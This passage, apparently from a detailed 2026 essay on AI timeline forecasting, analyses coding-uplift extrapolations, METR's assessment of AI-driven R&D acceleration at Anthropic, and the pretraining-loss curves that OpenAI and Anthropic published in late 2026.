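| Kokotajlo | 2030 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Halstead | | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The authors described the August forecasts as only slightly shorter than their previous ones, so most of the change must have come earlier in the year. They also said the dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible.

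The main change in August was to add coding uplift and revenue, alongside the time-horizon anchor, as ways to set the effective compute an AC requires. The Project had come to doubt the time-horizon anchor because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because the dispute over accelerating horizon growth remained unsettled.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the Project extrapolates uplift minus 1. In its simplest version the model needs only three numbers:

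months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
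| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The full AI Futures Model sets the required uplift at 32, which Kokotajlo thought slightly too high. Estimates of current uplift are disputed. An Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 gave an average of 4. A METR study published in February found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Changing current uplift from the lowest value to the highest moves the date by less than three years, compared with the 21 years Kwa found for a single time-horizon parameter.

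The doubling time also came partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

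Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR has found that developers do. If they always exaggerate by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time will still be correct, but the estimate of current uplift will be too high. They may also count low-value work they would never have done without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore proposes surveying employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that his timelines would shorten substantially if he learned that uplift was much higher than he expected.

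The Project had already made a rough revenue forecast in December 2025, when AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Kokotajlo had said that fourfold growth in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of that year.

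All three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which the Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the three versions differ only in their compute requirement and share the same assumptions about how compute and AI labor drive research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence on how much AI speeds up research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly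 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and RL, the training compute used in each area, staff numbers and surveys. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

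METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR marked where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as AECI. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Bot Mutiny report these results:

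| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

The 95% interval in the top row covers only errors in each model's score. Most of the alternatives in the second row, which assume different task difficulties, fit the data about equally well. For the overall judgment, METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

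Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, which could fit the public scores alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. This version also fits well and implies a smaller lasting acceleration, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. However, one chart with few models can't reliably separate the jump from the change in slope.

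METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the extra speed, "perhaps" 80%, to AI, but called that figure substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

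Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In August the company had reported publicly that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure also plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

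### How much faster researchers must be working

To double the pace of overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more physical compute. If algorithms supply half of that growth and physical compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

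Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current uplift is about 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

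The match is weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The answer also depends strongly on the weight given to labor. With a labor exponent of 0.35, the highest possible in Kwa's model, tripling research output through labor alone would take a 23-fold uplift, and with an exponent of 0.2 it would take more than 200-fold. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, Kwa probably gave labor too little weight, so a forecaster who trusts his weights has reason to look for another cause.

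Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold in its own safety policy at which AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The Project's November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their SAR forecast to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, and he had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

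The 1.7 combines METR's two main judgments. If overall progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, the part due to AI is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Other values within METR's range give quite different results:

| Overall pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 50% | 1.4 times |
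| 2 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.4 times |

If the speed-up were 1.3 times, there would be much less to explain. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thought forecasters should have expected a larger one.

The Project then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
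| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

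Most of these methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But most of them also depend on the same company's data, and employees may overstate their uplift. Outsiders may soon be able to check the automation figures more easily. Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify such numbers.

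The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The Project got it by discarding every simulation that did not reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, which eliminated nearly all of them. This filtering finds better parameters if only the parameters were wrong. But such a large surprise could also mean that the model's structure is wrong, which filtering can't correct. The Project looked for the source of its error and reached no strong conclusion. When it also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

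The authors themselves forecast that the SAR would arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These are large changes within three months, and METR's report was the biggest single reason for them.

### Reinforcement learning arriving late

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, and holds that each company sped up once, when it scaled up RL for reasoning. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because agents were still poor then. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was about the same size and also shows up in public scores, so the simplest explanation is that Anthropic scaled up RL later than OpenAI did.

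Several facts support this explanation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration across the industry. METR suspected that other causes mattered in late 2025, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, whose progress had accelerated sooner. The explanation is also compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since RL compute can grow many times over during a catch-up without adding much to the total.

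However, METR saw Anthropic's data on RL and its compute for each kind of training, and still attributed most of the current extra speed to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested this explanation directly. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's account implies that the company waited most of a year before scaling the method up.

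Future data could help separate the two explanations. If a one-time gain from RL is responsible, Anthropic should improve at a steady rate, as OpenAI did after 2024, and perhaps more slowly once RL takes up much of its budget. If AI assistance is responsible, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, unless a shortage of compute or ideas offsets the extra labor. A forecaster who accepts nostalgebraist's account has no reason to move the SAR forward by a year or more.

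Compute for experiments is another possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by some factor and the lab expands research compute by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the extra research effort. Applying that share to METR's 80% makes AI directly responsible for about 44% of the acceleration. The actual correction depends on how much research compute grew beyond its earlier trend. AI would still be the original reason the lab bought the extra compute, but further acceleration would require the lab to keep buying chips, and the feedback would no longer come from software alone.

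### Davidson's more cautious reading

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, even without more compute, until it produces superintelligence. He treats these as separate conclusions, though readers often merge them.

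He traces the feedback loop one link at a time. More capable AI supplies more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues multiply similar effects together in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Davidson changed his mind most about how much labor better models supply. In the period METR studied, capability rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and he would have expected a much smaller increase in labor from that. He also thinks research effort may raise capability somewhat more than he had believed. A forecaster who credits AI with less of the recent speed-up has to assume that research effort raises capability even more, unless hiring or experimental compute also accelerated.

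He changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly. Because training compute did not grow faster, the report is evidence against the extreme position that extra labor barely helps without faster compute growth. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a twofold acceleration is too small to test for a limit that high. Like Erdil, he also leaves open the possibility that many algorithms work only at larger scales. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

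Davidson is therefore less confident than the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion is coming, and thinks it "could still go either way". He still expects AI progress to become much faster once AI does all the research, even if progress never accelerates after that.

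## The pretraining-loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 assumed that pretraining was no longer the main source of progress. Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer this from leaks, prices and estimates of training runs. On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. OpenAI's figures support the assumption for 2023 to 2025 but contradict it for 2026.

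### Thirteen models on one set of code

OpenAI tested every base model on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of training. The loss is the average, over all tokens in the sample, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.904), or about 40%.

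The table combines the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 losses with approximate figures from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences in loss compound over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.12 nats per token, the probability a model assigns to the correct version of a 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000.

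Pachocki reports that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another. He expects further important abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses over time. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

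The slope of 0.022 averages two very different periods. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by about 0.08 in at most a little over a year. It then barely changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4 and that steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. The 2026 decline is no more than about two and a half times as fast as the decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's sevenfold figure is large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had improved so little in the years between.

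A change of tokenizer may have exaggerated that standstill. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts text into fewer, longer pieces than GPT-4's, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code and nobody corrected for this, GPT-4o's loss on GPT-4's scale would be 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.859. The improvement on GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. This correction would steepen the earlier line and reduce METR's ratio, but it would not remove a break that came almost two years after the tokenizer changed.

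### From loss to effective compute

To use these losses, a compute-based model has to convert them into effective compute, which requires a scaling law. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic finding: loss falls as a power law when developers increase model size, data and compute. With a floor added, the law for compute is

L = L_floor + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is effective compute. Some loss, L_floor, would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict every choice a programmer makes. The constant a sets the scale, and b sets how quickly the loss falls.

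This law has diminishing returns. With no floor and b at 0.045, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, so a loss of 0.90 falls to 0.81, then 0.73, then 0.66. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss should therefore fall by slightly less every year. A sudden acceleration would require much faster growth in effective compute or a change in the law itself.

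Rearranging the formula converts a drop in loss into a multiple of compute:

compute multiple = ((L_before − L_floor) / (L_after − L_floor))^(1/b)

At METR's later slope, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, such as from 0.90 to 0.78. OpenAI has not published its exponent, so an outsider has to use one from another source. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a company that builds coding models, gives losses on private code of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte for four sizes of training run. Measuring in bits per byte makes losses comparable across tokenizers. The last row below uses OpenAI's own losses, on the assumption that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute. All four rows use a loss floor of zero.

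| Source of the exponent | b | Compute multiple for a fall from 0.90 to 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | 0.045 | 25 |
| Magic, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 0.041 | 33 |
| Magic, 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 0.0175 | 3,500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.0165 | 5,700 |

The same drop in loss could therefore correspond to a 25-fold or a 5,700-fold increase in effective compute. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the first is about 16 months of progress and the second more than three and a half years. The true exponent for the last row could be smaller, because OpenAI's algorithms also improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or larger, if the tokenizer changed and the losses weren't corrected for it.

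The unknown floor adds more uncertainty. If it were 0.6, the part of the loss that compute can remove would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.18, or by 40%. With an exponent of 0.15, that would take 30 times as much compute, compared with only 2.6 times if there were no floor. Pachocki names the unknown floor as a weakness of the measure, since small improvements close to it would correspond to very large gains.

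At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows only sixfold in nine months, less than the increase needed in any row of the table. Between GPT-4 and November 2026, it would have grown about 6,000-fold at that rate. With the same exponents, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.78 corresponds to effective compute growing between 32-fold and 11,000-fold, a range that includes 6,000-fold. OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 could therefore have been returning to its old trend rather than moving ahead of it.

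### Why the fall steepened

The forum user gw makes a similar argument from public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. GPT-6.2 came five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then train larger models on chips it already had. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

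The size of the backlog makes this plausible. OpenAI's chip capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its flagship training runs barely grew. Algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year multiplies effective compute by another 12 over two years. If OpenAI had put both into one model, effective compute would have risen about 200-fold, which is more than enough for the first two rows of the table but far short of the last two.

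A lower estimate of algorithmic progress gives a smaller backlog. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's public training recipe and public data, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains equal about 1.9-fold a year. Two years at that rate would raise effective compute 3.5-fold and bring the combined backlog to about 60-fold, which would still cover Magic's first two exponents. But the experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and some improvements may help large models more.

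Magic's results show how much a training recipe can matter at a larger scale. On private code, its model matched the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. A developer that had neglected pretraining could therefore lower its loss a lot without a larger run. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time but doesn't give the compute behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Raschka says he would still like to see the compute figures.

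GPT-5.5 is also consistent with a backlog. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 decline only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had reached at least a year earlier.

AI-assisted research is another candidate, since METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If OpenAI's algorithmic progress normally multiplies effective compute by 3.5 a year, and AI doubled that pace for nine months, effective compute would end up about 2.6 times higher than otherwise. Tripling the pace would make it 6.5 times higher. Either speedup could contribute noticeably, but the backlog could contribute much more. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of AI-driven pretraining advances could conceivably come from 2027 onward.

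The test data could also have produced part of the break. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A developer that adds more code to its training data will usually lower its loss on code faster than on other text. If much of the sample is recent, models with later training data also have an advantage because they have seen newer programming tools. The choice of test can change results considerably. In Magic's comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Magic's recipe was 47 times as efficient on private code but only 15 times as efficient on mathematical reasoning.

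The backlog is the best single explanation because it accounts for both the long standstill and the timing of the break, but it doesn't exclude the others. OpenAI's coding agents may well have helped its staff fix the pretraining problems, in which case part of the delayed gain came from AI.

### Anthropic's curve

Data from a second company can help distinguish between these explanations. A backlog at OpenAI should not affect other developers' losses, while AI-assisted research should speed up progress at any leading lab that uses it heavily.

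According to Techkoll, METR wrote in an update to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. Each company tests on different data, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

Anthropic's weaker break suggests that much of OpenAI's was specific to OpenAI. But both companies saw some acceleration, which could have a shared cause, such as AI assistance, faster growth in training compute or better data. The acceleration at Anthropic also makes it less likely that OpenAI's break was purely an artefact of its code sample.

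Kaplan published the curve in reply to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone to set limits.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. A forecaster who ranked models by loss would also put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

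Kaplan's other two objections concern what developers would do under a limit. Developers could change the published loss by adjusting the training setup or the test format, according to oaoage. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. Developers could also put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. Loss would then become a poorer guide to capability just as regulators and forecasters began to rely on it.

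### Why the capability indices did not break

If a lower loss makes a model more capable, a sevenfold acceleration should be visible in capability scores. METR's researchers checked the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, and found no break in either at the corresponding time.

In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in which a model's benchmark score depends on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses additional output tokens. The balance between these two factors has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let a model use output tokens flexibly, so progress in either factor raises its score.

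Suppose a company's models gain 14 points of capability every year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from improvements to the base model and 12 from better use of tokens. In 2026, 10 come from the base model and 4 from better use of tokens. The loss curve bends sharply between the two years even though the capability trend stays straight.

The history of OpenAI's models fits the first half of this account. As nostalgebraist found, the company's progress on the ECI sped up in 2024, when its loss was nearly flat. In 2026, loss began to fall faster, but there was no break in the capability trend.

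The second half is harder to reconcile with the numbers. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the public ECI rose by about 9 points. At that rate, a fall of 0.12 should have added about 38 points in nine months, but the frontier gains about 14 points a year, or 10 or 11 in nine months. Better use of tokens would so have had to contribute about minus 27 points, although nothing suggests that models became worse at reasoning at length.

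A given fall in loss must therefore have become less valuable. GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o may have come partly from better post-training, in which case 9 points overstates the effect of the lower loss. The 2026 fall in loss may also be partly specific to code. Or long reasoning may already have supplied much of what a better base model adds. A model that can check its work over thousands of tokens recovers from many errors that a stronger base model would not make, so a better base model would mainly save tokens rather than raise the score.

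Researchers could test this last possibility by scoring the same models with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the base models improved as much as the loss suggests, progress under that limit should have accelerated in 2026. If it didn't accelerate, the drop in loss probably reflects a smaller gain in general capability than METR's chart implies. The note is a preliminary hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

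The ECI's scale is a further complication, because equal falls in loss need not produce equal gains in points. The absence of a break is informative because the change in slope was so large, but a smaller acceleration in base-model quality could easily go unnoticed.

### Which timeline models the curves support

The releases partly support models that count only pretraining, such as Cotra's biological anchors. Pretraining had not reached a limit, and OpenAI improved its base models greatly once it returned to them. But pretraining was a poor measure of the rest of AI progress. A forecaster who followed only pretraining would have expected almost no progress at OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then a leap in 2026, whereas the ECI rose quickly in both periods.

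A model that extrapolates the ECI or the time horizon does better on this evidence. Forecasters who extended the ECI's post-2024 slope got 2026 about right without knowing anything about OpenAI's pretraining. However, such a model can't use the information in the new loss curves. A better base model can make later RL more productive, and the largest gains from the 2026 base models may not yet have appeared in released products. If so, capability would start rising faster some time after the loss curve changed, and an extrapolation would not predict it.

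The curves best support models that count all of a developer's compute. OpenAI's total capacity grew steadily while the company moved its effort from pretraining to RL and reasoning, then partly back. Total compute matches the steady rise in capability better than the compute devoted to any single use. Whitfill and colleagues built their slowdown model on total compute, and the AI Futures Model similarly uses effective compute without separating RL from pretraining.

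That support is limited because both models attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better algorithms, and OpenAI's figures don't show how large that part was. If forecasters knew the training compute for each of the 13 models, they could separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and estimate an exponent for OpenAI's own code. They could then narrow a conversion that currently ranges from 25-fold to 5,700-fold.
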